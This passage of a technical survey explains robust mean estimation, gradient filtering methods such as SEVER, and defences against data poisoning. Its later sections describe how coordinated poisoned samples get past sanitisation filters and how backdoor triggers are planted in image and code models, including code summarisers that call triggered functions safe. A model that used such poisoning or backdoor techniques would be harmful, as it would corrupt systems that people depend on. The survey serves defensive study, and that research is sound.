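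The streaming paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues avoids this by filtering in all the suspicious directions at once. Its algorithm subtracts from the covariance matrix roughly what clean data would contribute, and raises the result, B, to the power log d. This shrinks the directions with little excess variance relative to those near the maximum. The score of a sample x is the squared length of B^(log d) (x − mean), which is large if x lies far out in any of the worst directions. Approximate scores are enough, so the algorithm computes them from a few random projections. The number of rounds grows only with powers of log(d/ε), and the total running time is nearly proportional to nd, the size of the dataset.

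The same paper adapts the method to a single pass over a stream of independent samples. Earlier algorithms needed memory proportional to at least d², while this one needs little more than d. But it requires more data, about d²/ε samples when the variance is bounded, and assumes that the adversary fixes the contaminated distribution beforehand.

### Reweighting as an optimisation problem

Along with the filter, the 2016 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues gave an algorithm that keeps all the samples and searches for good weights for them. No weight may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), so the weight cannot concentrate on a few points, and the weighted data must have a covariance close to that of the clean data. Any weights that meet both conditions give an accurate mean, by the same reasoning as in the covariance lemma. The search used convex programming and was too slow for large problems.

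Later researchers restated the task as minimising the largest variance of the weighted data, which they did in simple steps that each need only one top eigenvector. The variance depends on the weighted mean, which moves as the weights change, so the problem isn't convex and an algorithm might get stuck at a poor solution. Cheng, Diakonikolas, Ge and Soltanolkotabi proved, according to Oliveira and colleagues, that every point where the algorithm could get stuck gives an accurate mean. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt then showed that this holds for ε below 1/3 and can fail badly above it.

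The 2026 paper explains why the simple steps work. The problem would be convex if it were centred on the true mean μ instead of the weighted mean. The analyst doesn't know μ, but Oliveira and colleagues prove that steps computed from the weighted mean also make progress on the convex problem. Their methods are forms of *mirror descent*, which lowers the weights of high-scoring samples a little at a time and keeps all weights below the cap. If the clean covariance is known, the contamination error is of order ν_p ε^(1 − 1/p) for whichever p makes it smallest. This is the trimmed mean's bound for single numbers, with ν_p taken in the worst direction. The analyst doesn't have to know p or ν_p.

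The analyst still has to know roughly how many outliers there are. The cap on the weights lets the method remove slightly more weight than the outliers hold. For 10,000 samples with ε = 0.05, a 10% margin and a failure probability of 1%, it can remove the weight of 556 samples. This removable share has to stay below a third, and the methods broke down at that limit in the paper's numerical experiments.

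The basic methods converge slowly. The error from stopping after T steps shrinks as T^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. In a variant, this error shrinks as T^(−1/2), so the same reduction takes only 100 times as many steps, but each step requires more computation and the analyst has to know the largest clean variance.

### Sparse means

The filter can use fewer samples if only k of the d coordinates of the mean differ from zero. The 2019 filter by Diakonikolas and colleagues needs about k² log d/ε² samples from a normal distribution with known covariance, and has the usual error of order ε√log(1/ε). With d = 10,000 and k = 10, k² log d is about 920, so this filter needs roughly a tenth as many samples as the ordinary one.

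Only directions with at most 2k non-zero coordinates matter for this estimate, but finding the one with the largest variance is computationally hard. The filter instead uses the fact that any such direction involves at most 4k² entries of the covariance matrix. It finds the 4k² entries that deviate most from their clean values. If these deviations are small when taken together, no such direction can have much excess variance, and the filter stops. Otherwise, it scores the samples by their contribution to those entries. The dependence on k² matches a lower bound for statistical query algorithms.

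*Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* requires the clean data to be stable only in sparse directions. It separates the search for a sparse direction with excess variance from the filtering, so the filter can take its scores from any routine that either certifies that no such direction exists or returns evidence of one. A faster search therefore gives a faster filter.

### Weaker adversaries

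*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls even Huber's model quite pessimistic, because it leaves an error that no amount of data can remove. Milder assumptions about the outliers can allow better estimates, but the paper notes that little is known about such assumptions in high dimensions.

*Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) studies an adversary who chooses a centre for each sample before noise is added. All but a limited share of the centres must equal μ. Because each sample is its centre plus random noise, the adversary cannot place an outlier precisely. If the Fourier transform of the noise distribution decays slowly enough, an efficient algorithm can make the error as small as desired, given enough data. The method relies on a stronger assumption about how the data became corrupted, which suits some applications, such as large sets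 of statistical tests where most results share one unknown centre.

In *realizable contamination*, another milder model, the adversary may not add arbitrary points. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) gives a spectral algorithm for this model. The algorithm first produces a short list of candidate means, at least one of which is close to the true mean. For each pair of candidates, it then estimates the mean along the line between them and rejects the candidate farther from that estimate. The median or trimmed mean is good enough for this step because there are only a few directions to check.

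### Choosing ε and the thresholds

The constants in the proofs are too conservative for practical use. In the 400-dimensional example, if the adversary moves its outliers in from 20 to 12 along the diagonal, the variance in that direction is 7.8. This is below the stopping threshold of 9, so the filter returns the ordinary mean, with an error of 0.6. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation of the 2016 filter removed no outliers in many realistic cases.

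Sampling noise limits how far the analyst can lower the threshold. Even in clean data, the largest variance over all directions exceeds 1, because the samples are more spread out in some directions by chance. For normal data, this largest variance is about (1 + √(d/n))². In 400 dimensions, it is 1.44 with 10,000 samples and 1.10 with 160,000. With a threshold of 1.2 and only 10,000 samples, the filter would keep deleting clean samples after removing the last outlier.

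The random-threshold filter doesn't use ε, but it needs a bound on the clean variance to scale its stopping threshold. In the sub-Gaussian filter, ε determines both when to stop and what to remove. If the analyst's guess for ε is too high, the filter stops early and leaves a larger error. If the guess is too low, the stopping threshold may be below the variance of the clean data, and the filter may remove clean samples. An analyst with no good guess can try decreasing values, as for single numbers, using balls around the estimates instead of intervals.

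Diakonikolas and colleagues also made two changes that have less theoretical support but improved the results. They measured distances along v from the median instead of the mean, since outliers move the median less. In the original example, this raises the outliers' share of the total score from 90% to 95%. They also adjusted the removal threshold automatically until the filter discarded between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected share ε of the samples. This helped most when estimating covariances, but it makes a reasonable guess for ε more important.

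### The first experiments

The paper, which first appeared in 2017, tested these filters on a laptop. To test estimates of the mean, it used normally distributed data in 100 to 400 dimensions with 10% outliers and up to 400,000 samples, far more than in Huber's 2,000 by 50 table.

The clean mean was (1, 1, …, 1). Half of the outliers had random coordinates of 0 or 1, and the other half were zero except for two larger coordinates. In 400 dimensions, these outliers move the ordinary mean by about 1.5, although most of them lie no further from the true mean than clean samples. The ordinary mean, distance-based pruning, the geometric median and a method based on random subsamples all became less accurate as the dimension grew. The filter was almost as accurate as the average of the clean samples alone, and the method of Lai, Rao and Vempala came second.

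The covariance tests used 5% outliers. They stopped at 100 dimensions because the fourth-moment calculations ran out of memory beyond that. In the higher dimensions, the filter's error was about 0.0001 higher than the error from the clean samples alone, while the error of Lai, Rao and Vempala's method was between 0.1 and 2 higher. Results were similar for several kinds of noise, but the tests didn't include an adversary who designed the outliers around the filter's thresholds.

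They also used real genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans. In 2008, Novembre and colleagues had plotted these data along their two directions of largest variance and obtained a recognisable map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues added artificial outliers to a 20-dimensional version of the data, which destroyed the map. Pruning didn't restore it, but the filter mostly did. The method of Lai, Rao and Vempala gave a similar but more distorted map. Diakonikolas and colleagues judged these maps by eye because the true covariance is unknown.

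The filter removed most of the artificial points, but also some that represented real people, particularly people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey, and the authors thought it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers in a mostly Western European sample.

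## Filtering in regression and model training

In regression, each sample pairs a vector of inputs x with a number y, its *label*, which a model should predict from the inputs. A linear model predicts w·x, where w is a vector of weights, and *least squares* chooses the weights that minimise the average squared prediction error. Running the spectral filter on the inputs does not fully protect the weights, because an outlier can have typical inputs and a label that is typical overall but wrong for those inputs.

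Suppose each sample has two inputs, each either 1 or −1, and the label is their sum, so the true weights are (1, 1). The clean data contain five samples of each of the four possible inputs. An adversary adds two samples with inputs (1, 1) and label −2. A quarter of the clean samples have these inputs, and another quarter have this label, so a filter that uses only inputs or only labels cannot distinguish the outliers from those clean samples. Least squares on all 22 samples gives weights of (0.67, 0.67), which are a third too small.

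### Each sample's pull on the fit

The harm is visible in the *gradient* of each sample's loss, the vector of rates at which the loss changes as each weight increases. For the loss ½(w·x − y)², the gradient is x(w·x − y), the inputs multiplied by the prediction error. Each sample pulls the weights in the opposite direction to its gradient, and at the least-squares fit all the pulls cancel. In the example, ten clean samples each pull both weights up by 0.67, and the two outliers each pull both down by 3.33.

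A few outliers can keep the fitted parameters away from their true values only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction. This raises the variance of the gradients in that direction, just as outliers that shift a mean raise the variance of the data. Estimating a mean is a special case in which the loss is half the squared distance from the parameter w to the sample x. The gradient is then w − x, so filtering the gradients is the same as filtering the samples.

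### SEVER

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, turned this into an algorithm that works with any ordinary learner that can minimise a loss:

1. Fit the model to the current samples.
2. Compute each sample's gradient at the fitted weights and subtract the average gradient.
3. Put these centred gradients in a table with one row per sample, and find its *top singular vector* v, the direction in which the gradients vary most.
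4. Score each sample by the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
5. If the average score is below a stopping threshold, return the fitted weights.
6. Otherwise, draw a number at random between 0 and the largest score, remove every sample that scores at least that much, and return to step 1.

A sample's chance of removal is its score divided by the largest score, as in the random-threshold filter for means. In the example, v is the diagonal direction, and the first round gives these scores:

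| Samples | Label | Prediction | Gradient | Score | Chance of removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 clean, inputs (1, 1) | 2 | 1.33 | (−0.67, −0.67) | 0.89 | 4% |
| 5 clean, inputs (−1, −1) | −2 | −1.33 | (−0.67, −0.67) | 0.89 | 4% |
| 10 clean, inputs (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0% |
| 2 outliers, inputs (1, 1) | −2 | 1.33 | (3.33, 3.33) | 22.2 | 100% |

The average score is 2.4, which is above the stopping threshold of 1, so the filter runs. It always removes both outliers. With probability 96% it removes nothing else. The second fit then gives exactly (1, 1), every gradient is zero, and the algorithm stops. In the other 4% of cases, the filter also removes the ten clean samples that score 0.89. The remaining samples constrain the two weights to be equal but don't determine their size.

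### Outliers with ordinary losses

In this small example, removing the samples with the largest losses would also have worked. In many dimensions it can fail, as an attack from the SEVER paper shows. In the simplest form of the attack, the adversary adds m identical outliers to the clean samples. Each has the label −1, and its input vector is the sum of y·x over the clean samples, divided by m. At w = 0, the outliers' gradients cancel those of the clean samples, so least squares returns zero weights and the model predicts 0 for every input.

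Take 500 independent standard normal inputs, true weights that form a vector of length 1, almost no label noise, and one outlier for every ten clean samples. Ignoring sampling noise, each outlier then looks ordinary in several respects:

- Its input vector has length 10, while a clean one typically has length 22.
- Its loss is 0.5, the same as the average clean loss.
- Its gradient has length 10, less than about two thirds of the clean gradients.

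But the outliers' gradients all point in the direction of the true weights. Each has a component of 10 in that direction, while the clean gradients average −1. The outliers therefore score 100 each and the clean samples 3 on average, so the outliers account for about three quarters of the total score.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem for SEVER assumes that at least a fraction 1 − ε of the samples are well behaved. At every w in the region searched, their gradients must have variance at most σ² in every direction, and their average gradient must lie within σ√ε of the true gradient, which is the average over the clean distribution. Then, with probability at least 9/10, SEVER returns an *approximate critical point* of the true average loss, meaning weights from which no small change lowers that loss at a rate above order σ√ε plus any error the learner makes in its own minimisation.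 The bound does not grow with the number of weights, and it holds under strong contamination.

The proof bounds the number of clean samples removed by the same argument as for the random-threshold filter for means. When the filter stops, the remaining gradients have a variance of order σ², so their average is within order σ√ε of the true gradient. The learner has just made that average nearly zero, so the true gradient must be small too.

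For a convex loss, such as the squared loss in linear regression, a small gradient means the weights are nearly optimal. The excess loss is at most of order σ√ε × R, where R is the radius of the region searched. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least ξ in every direction, the bound is of order εσ²/ξ. With σ = 1, ε = 0.05, R = 10 and ξ = 1, these bounds are 2.2 and 0.05, ignoring constants.

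Neural networks have non-convex losses. The theorem still applies if the gradients meet its assumptions, but a critical point of such a loss may be a poor solution. Outliers could steer training from a good critical point to a bad one without violating the guarantee, since the true gradient is small at both.

Linear regression takes extra work because the variance of the clean gradients grows with the square of the distance between w and the true weights, so no small σ is valid over a large region. Diakonikolas and colleagues run SEVER repeatedly, each time in a smaller region around the last answer, where a smaller σ applies. Their proof requires about d⁵/ε² samples for d inputs. With 500 inputs and ε = 0.05, that is more than 10^16 samples.

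### The experiments of 2018

The experiments used a simpler algorithm and far fewer samples than this. The algorithm removed the highest-scoring samples in each round, always the same share, and stopped after a fixed number of rounds. The adversary only added outliers, whereas the theorem also allows it to delete clean samples.

Diakonikolas and colleagues compared SEVER with six baselines. One was training with no defence. Four were filters that scored samples by, respectively, the distance of the input from the mean, the loss, the length of the gradient, and the length of the centred gradient. The last was RANSAC, which fits the model to many random subsets and keeps the best fit. They chose that fit by its test error, which gave RANSAC an unfair advantage.

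The regression tests used *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. One dataset came from drug discovery and had 3,084 training samples with 410 inputs each. The outliers followed the attack described above, with label and input scale tuned to defeat the baselines. With 10% outliers, SEVER had a mean squared test error of 1.42, a modest improvement on the best baseline's 1.51. The worst baseline had an error of 2.33, and the error without outliers was 1.23. Most of the other filters did worse than no defence because they mainly removed clean samples, which gave the outliers more influence.

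SEVER began to clearly outperform the baselines at about 5.5% outliers on the drug data, and at about 1.5% on synthetic data with 5,000 training samples and 500 inputs. With very few outliers, every defence gave a lower error on the drug data than training on the unattacked data, which probably already contained some bad samples.

The spam tests used a *support vector machine*, a linear classifier, trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus with 5,116 inputs each. The outliers came from a data-poisoning method by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, run with 96 settings. The error rate without outliers was 3%. With 1% outliers, about 41 emails, the worst attack on each method raised the error rate to 7.3% for SEVER and to between 13.4% and 20.5% for the baselines.

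With 3% outliers, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.5%. The error was at most 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks at this level but much higher for the other six. A support vector machine's loss is zero for any sample that it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, so the sample's gradient and score are also zero. In these six attacks, the model at first classified some of the outliers correctly, and they got high scores only after the filter had removed others. The experiments allowed two rounds of removal. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six, but the experimenters added it after seeing the failures, and an analyst facing an unknown attack may not get such feedback.

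The proofs guarantee much less for classifiers of this kind. With about d/ε samples, the bound on the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 for ε = 0.01, while a model with all its weights at zero has a loss of 1. The proofs also assume that the clean gradients have low variance in every direction, but Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real datasets often have a few directions with high variance.

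### Filtering the inputs first

For linear regression, one can instead filter the inputs once and then use a loss that limits the effect of large prediction errors. *Least absolute deviations* minimises the sum of the absolute errors. The *Huber loss* is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a cutoff, so a sample's influence on the fit stops increasing with its error past that point.

These losses are robust to bad labels, but a single sample with extreme inputs can ruin the fit. Suppose 100 clean samples each have one standard normal input, and an outlier has an input of 1,000. The absolute values of the clean inputs add up to about 80. Changing the slope by t from the value that fits the outlier exactly raises the outlier's error by 1,000t and lowers the total error on the clean samples by at most about 80t. Least absolute deviations therefore fits the outlier exactly, and the adversary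 can produce any slope by choosing the outlier's label.

*Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2021) runs the spectral filter on the inputs to remove such samples, then fits the rest with one of these classical methods. This controls both factors of the gradient, which is the product of the inputs and the prediction error. The filter leaves inputs that are stable in the sense defined for vectors, so a small group of samples cannot have large inputs in a common direction. The Huber loss caps the error at its cutoff. In the opening example, the outliers have ordinary inputs and pass the filter, but a Huber loss with a cutoff of 1 reduces each one's downward pull from 3.33 to 1, so the fitted weights are (0.9, 0.9) instead of (0.67, 0.67).

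The table gives the order of this method's error due to contamination. σ is the standard deviation of the label noise, which must be independent of the inputs. The last column uses σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants.

| Clean inputs | Error | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, known covariance | σε√log(1/ε) | 0.09 |
| Bounded fourth moments, known covariance | σε^(3/4) | 0.11 |
| Bounded fourth moments, unknown variances between 1/2 and 2 | σ√ε | 0.22 |

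Pensia and colleagues prove weaker bounds for least absolute deviations, but this method needs no cutoff. They improve its accuracy with a final correction based on robust mean estimation. When the inputs have mean zero and identity covariance, the clean average of x(y − w·x) equals the true weights minus w. Adding a robust estimate of this average to w therefore moves the fit closer to the true weights. The average is the negative gradient, so the correction is a final step of gradient filtering.

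Filtering the inputs first is simple and needs only one filtering stage. The proofs for this method cover linear regression when the analyst knows the inputs' covariance at least roughly, whereas SEVER can work with any loss that has gradients.

### Filtering at every step, or between fits

SEVER filters only after the learner finishes a fit. The filter can instead run at every step of *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves the weights w a short way against the average gradient. Each step then uses a robust estimate of that average. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe this variant, which Prasad and colleagues developed independently. This variant needs weaker assumptions, since a different set of samples may be well behaved at each w. But it has to process the whole dataset at every step, and it does not keep a record of which samples it removed earlier. In practice, SEVER often needed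 only a few fits, and each could use existing software.

Both methods lose accuracy when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The *condition number* κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the inputs over all directions. An error in the weights along the direction of smallest variance produces a gradient only 1/κ as large as an equal error along the direction of largest variance, so errors in the estimated gradient can hide it. The proofs for both methods require εκ² to be small and show that the fitted model's predictions typically differ from those of the true weights by an amount of order σκ√ε.

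In *Robust Regression Revisited*, Jambulapati, Li and colleagues (2021) reduce this error to σ√(κε) and require only that εκ be small. With ε = 0.01 and κ = 9, the error falls from 0.9σ to 0.3σ, ignoring constants. Their algorithm alternates between refitting and down-weighting samples with suspicious gradients, much as SEVER does. They prove that the fitted weights are accurate if the average gradient is near zero and the gradients have low variance.

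The two conditions are hard to meet at once. Refitting brings the average gradient to zero but changes every sample's gradient, which may raise the variance again. Filtering lowers the variance but changes the average. To show that the algorithm doesn't alternate between the two steps forever, Jambulapati and colleagues track the total loss of the weighted data, which both steps reduce. If a refit barely reduces this loss, the average gradient was already near zero and the algorithm can stop. The number of refits is therefore of order 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the number of inputs.

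### How many samples regression needs

The analysis by Jambulapati and colleagues requires about d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ samples. Adil, Błasiok and colleagues proved in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (May 2026) that d/ε⁴ samples are enough for the same algorithm if the inputs are normally distributed, even when their covariance is unknown.

The improvement comes from a better proof. The filter requires the clean gradients to have low variance whichever direction the current fit is wrong in, and the number of directions the proof must cover grows exponentially with d. In the earlier analysis, the bound on the probability of failure in each direction was about e^(−n/d), so n had to reach d² to guarantee success in all of them at once. For normal inputs, the components in perpendicular directions are independent. Adil and colleagues use this to prove a much smaller bound for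 each direction, so n has to grow only in proportion to d, up to logarithmic factors.

The table compares efficient methods for normal inputs with unknown covariance. The sample counts in the last column are for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05 and leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Error | Must be small | Samples | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEVER, original analysis | σκ√ε | εκ² | d⁵/ε² | 4 × 10^22 |
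| Filtered gradient descent | σκ√ε | εκ² | d/ε | 200,000 |
| Alternating, 2021 analysis | σ√(κε) | εκ | d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ | 8 × 10^11 |
| Alternating, 2026 analysis | σ√(κε) | εκ | d/ε⁴ | 1.6 × 10^9 |
| Estimating the covariance first | σε log(1/ε) | ε | d²/ε² | 4 × 10^10 |

An analyst with enough data can avoid the dependence on κ by estimating the covariance robustly and rescaling the inputs so that κ is close to 1. The alternating method needs fewer samples than this approach only if d is larger than 1/ε², which is 400 for ε = 0.05.

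Adil and colleagues also give evidence that fast algorithms cannot do much better. When εκ is small, a statistical query algorithm with an error well below √(κε) must make either exponentially many queries or at least one that takes about d² samples to answer. This bound contains a factor that shrinks exponentially as 1/ε grows, so it is informative only when ε is at least of order 1/log d.

A second lower bound concerns larger values of εκ, where the alternating method has no guarantee. It applies to algorithms based on low-degree polynomials of the data, a class that includes many spectral methods. Such an algorithm may need about dε²κ² or ε²d² samples, whichever is smaller, to do much better than setting every weight to zero. With d = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and κ = 50, that is 250,000 samples, or 25 per input. This bound holds even under Huber contamination. It is an open question whether an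 efficient algorithm can succeed with dε²κ² samples when κ is below √d.

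## Checking a filter: corrupted data that passes it

Real datasets often violate the assumptions of these theorems or have too few samples for them to apply, so analysts also test filters by planting outliers. The result depends heavily on which outliers they plant. A filter that removes crude outliers may still fail against an *adaptive adversary*, who knows how the filter works and chooses outliers it will keep. The contamination fraction ε is again the share of individual training samples that are corrupted.

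### What to measure

A filter's *detection rate*, the share of outliers it removes, doesn't measure how many outliers remain for the model to learn from. If an adversary plants 1,000 outliers in the training data and the filter removes 900, the detection rate is 90% and 100 outliers remain. If the adversary plants only 100 and the filter removes half, the detection rate falls to 50%, but only 50 remain. Whether the remaining outliers do any harm depends on the model and the attack, so the tester has to retrain the model on the filtered data and measure the damage.

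The filter in this example also removes 600 of the clean samples, or 0.6%. That is a small loss if they are typical, but a large one if they all come from the same rare group, like the four people from Turkey in the genetic data. Losing a rare group may barely change average accuracy, so the tester should also check which clean samples the filter removed.

### Five filters against an adversary who knew them

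Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested a common defence called *data sanitisation*, which removes anomalous samples and then trains the model as usual. They used five filters, which scored samples by:

- distance from the mean of their class
- distance from that mean along the line between the two class means
- loss under a model trained on all the data
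- distance from a low-dimensional subspace that contains most of the data
- distance from the fifth-nearest sample.

Each filter removed the highest-scoring 5% of each class, and a support vector machine learned from the rest. The adversary could add outliers amounting to 3% of the clean data. It knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, and it designed its outliers to get past all five filters. Koh and colleagues then ran each filter separately. The table gives the error under whichever filter did best. (The fourth column is for comparison with the theory below.)

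| Dataset | Training samples | Inputs per sample (d) | d/ε | Test error, no outliers | Test error, 3% outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten digits) | 13,007 | 784 | 26,000 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 68,000 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 171,000 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3,000,000 | 12% | 29% |

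On the Enron dataset, the adversary added about 124 emails and each filter removed about 213, so each filter could have removed every email the adversary added. Koh and colleagues tried existing attacks, and none got past the filters. A test with only those attacks would have made all five filters look safe.

The filters scored samples one at a time, but the adversary coordinated its outliers. A filter that measures distances to neighbours gives a normal score to an outlier with other outliers close by. A group of similar outliers can also pull the subspace or the fitted model towards itself, which lowers the scores of all its members. The class means are harder to shift with 3% of the data, but a filter based on them keeps any sample within a certain distance, and the combined effect of outliers within that distance can still be harmful.

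The distance filter at least kept the adversary from changing the model arbitrarily, because it limited each sample's distance from the class mean. The loss filter greatly reduced the damage when the analyst trained the model differently from how the adversary had expected. A more cautious adversary could allow for this, so an analyst shouldn't rely on keeping the training procedure secret. Stronger regularisation, a heavier penalty on large weights, limits the influence of each sample, but it generally increased the error under the distance filter because the model then fitted the clean data less well.

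### What the five filters did not check

These results are consistent with the proven bounds. The spectral filter and SEVER also let individual outliers through, but they keep filtering until the remaining samples pass a joint test of their variance. The five filters each removed a fixed share of the samples once and never checked the combined effect of those that remained.

Adding such a test would not have guaranteed a good result on these datasets. SEVER's bound for support vector machines requires about d/ε samples. All four datasets are smaller than that, MNIST-1-7 by a factor of two and IMDB by a factor of more than 100. Even with enough data, the bound on the excess loss would be about 0.42 for ε = 0.03, ignoring constants. In the SEVER paper's experiments, the method kept the error on the Enron data to 13.5% with 3% outliers, but Koh and colleagues proposed attacking it directly before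 trusting it.

An analyst can sometimes compute an upper limit on the damage for a particular dataset. In 2017, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated such a limit on the test loss that any adversary could cause despite the two filters based on class means. The limits showed that these filters could protect MNIST-1-7 and, to a lesser extent, Dogfish when ε was small. They did not show this for Enron or IMDB, where the later attacks did the most damage. Koh and colleagues suspect that datasets are more vulnerable when they have many inputs and their classes overlap, but they consider the question open.

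They also doubt that better anomaly detectors would solve the problem. Even an analyst who knew the exact normal distribution of the clean data could not stop an adversary from adding plausible samples that all deviate in the same direction.

The loss function is part of the problem. A model that directly minimised its number of mistakes would have an error rate on the clean training data at most ε/(1 − ε) higher, or about 3 percentage points here. This is computationally hard, so learners minimise a smoother loss instead. That loss has no upper limit, so a few badly fitted outliers have a large influence.

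### Backdoors and average error

The attacks on Enron and IMDB raised the error on ordinary inputs. In a *backdoor* attack, the outliers train the model to respond in a certain way to a *trigger*, such as a mark on an image or an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

The bounds for SEVER and similar methods limit the average loss over the clean distribution, and inputs with a rare trigger barely affect this average. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the outliers add at most 0.1 percentage points to the average error, and that one ordinary input in a million contains the trigger. The model could get every such input wrong and add only 0.0001 percentage points. But the adversary can put the trigger in every input it submits. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary inputs, even a perfect bound on the average error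 doesn't restrict what the model does when the trigger appears.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, adapted the spectral filter to look for backdoors in neural networks:

1. Train the network on all the data.
2. Record each sample's *representation*, the vector of values that the sample produces in one of the network's later layers.
3. Within each class, subtract the mean representation and find the direction of largest variance.
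4. Score each sample by its squared component in that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring samples from each class, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of outliers.
6. Train a new network on the rest.

The method works on representations because the network learns to treat the trigger as strong evidence for the adversary's chosen class. This separates the outliers from the clean samples in that class. When Tran and colleagues applied the filter directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

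Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images in ten equal classes, to which they added 250 or 500 images with a small mark and the wrong label. In the main results with 500 outliers, the network assigned at least 89.8% of marked test images to the adversary's class. After filtering and retraining, this rate fell to within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. With 250 outliers, the filter missed 57 in the worst case, but these were too few to preserve the backdoor. The retrained network misclassified 2.0% of marked images, compared with 1.2% for the clean network.

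The filter has to run on every class, since the analyst doesn't know which one the adversary chose. With 250 outliers, it removes 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of these are clean, which is 7% of the clean data. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92% and 93%, though losing a rare kind of image would not noticeably change that average.

Tran and colleagues also prove when the filter can separate outliers from clean samples. Let ε be the share of outliers within one class, and suppose that each group has variance at most σ² in every direction. The filter separates the groups reliably if their means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart. That distance is about 11σ for ε = 5%, 24σ for 1% and 77σ for 0.1%. Rarer outliers have to be further away because they contribute less to the variance that the filter detects.

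The outliers that the filter misses are mostly harmless when the aim is to estimate a mean. Outliers at a distance of σ√(6/ε) move the mean by only ε times that distance, or σ√(6ε), and the best estimators make errors of the same order. But the missed outliers may be enough to create a backdoor. Tran and colleagues also tried several filters for robust training, including SEVER, and found that these filters could not reliably detect the backdoor samples. One likely reason is that a network that has learned the backdoor fits these samples well, so their gradients are small.

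### SPECTRE: rescaling the representations first

Spectral signatures can also fail if the clean representations vary a lot in a direction unrelated to the trigger. Suppose the clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the samples are outliers at a single point, 8 away from the clean mean in the second direction. The total variance is 95 in the first direction and about 4 in the second, so the filter scores samples along the first. All the outliers lie at the centre in that direction, so the filter removes only clean samples.

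A later method, SPECTRE, first makes a robust estimate of the covariance of the clean representations, then rescales the data so that the clean variance is about the same in every direction. In the example, this divides the first coordinate by 10. The variances become 0.95 and 4, so the filter now uses the correct direction, the second coordinate.

The covariance estimate has to be robust, because rescaling with the ordinary covariance would make both variances equal to 1 and hide the outliers. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that filtering can fail without rescaling, and also when the rescaling uses a covariance that isn't robust. In its constructed examples, filtering does not reduce the share of outliers and may increase it.

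*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested spectral signatures and SPECTRE on distilled datasets, small synthetic training sets that replace much larger ones. Spectral signatures could not detect the backdoored samples. SPECTRE detected them on some datasets but could not separate them from the clean samples on CIFAR-10.

### Backdoors in code models

Spectral signatures have several settings, and a poor choice can make them useless. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, studied models that summarise Python functions in one sentence. The adversary inserted triggers that didn't change what the functions did, and paired them with a fixed summary that described the function as safe. Without a filter, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when outliers made up only 1% of the data.

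Earlier work on code models usually scored samples along the ten directions of largest variance and removed 1.5 times the assumed number of outliers. Le and colleagues compared this with 28 combinations of settings. The table gives the attack's success rate after filtering and retraining, for the usual settings and for the best ones.

| Trigger | 1% outliers | 5% outliers | 10% outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
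| Same code every time | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Code generated by random rules | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Adapted to each function | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

Le and colleagues count six cases out of nine in which the usual settings were not the best, although in one of the six the attack failed under both the usual and the best settings. But they identified the best settings by measuring how often each attack succeeded, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

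One suggestion is to use more directions when outliers are rare and fewer when outliers are common. The evidence for the first part is strong. With 1% outliers, attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average when the filter used at least ten directions, and 98% of the time when it used three or fewer. With 5% or 10% outliers, fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences were well within the margins of error.

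The detection rate predicted the final damage poorly. Over all settings, its rank correlation with the attack's failure rate was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of remaining samples that were clean. The clean share also reflects the initial number of outliers, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. If the number of outliers is fixed, the two measures should rank filters almost identically, yet Le and colleagues report correlations of about 0 for the detection rate and 0.57 for the clean share at both 5% and 10% outliers.

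The share of outliers left in the data can be a misleading measure of how well a filter works. In a test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with triggers generated by random rules, about 0.04% of the remaining samples were outliers under both the usual and improved settings. But the attack succeeded 100% of the time with the usual settings and 50% with the improved ones.

Le and colleagues also report a "false positive rate", which they define as the share of removed samples that were clean. This differs from the share of clean samples that the filter removed. If 1% of the data are outliers and the filter removes 15% of the data, at least 93% of the removed samples are clean, and the filter removes at least 14% of the clean data.

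### When 250 documents are enough

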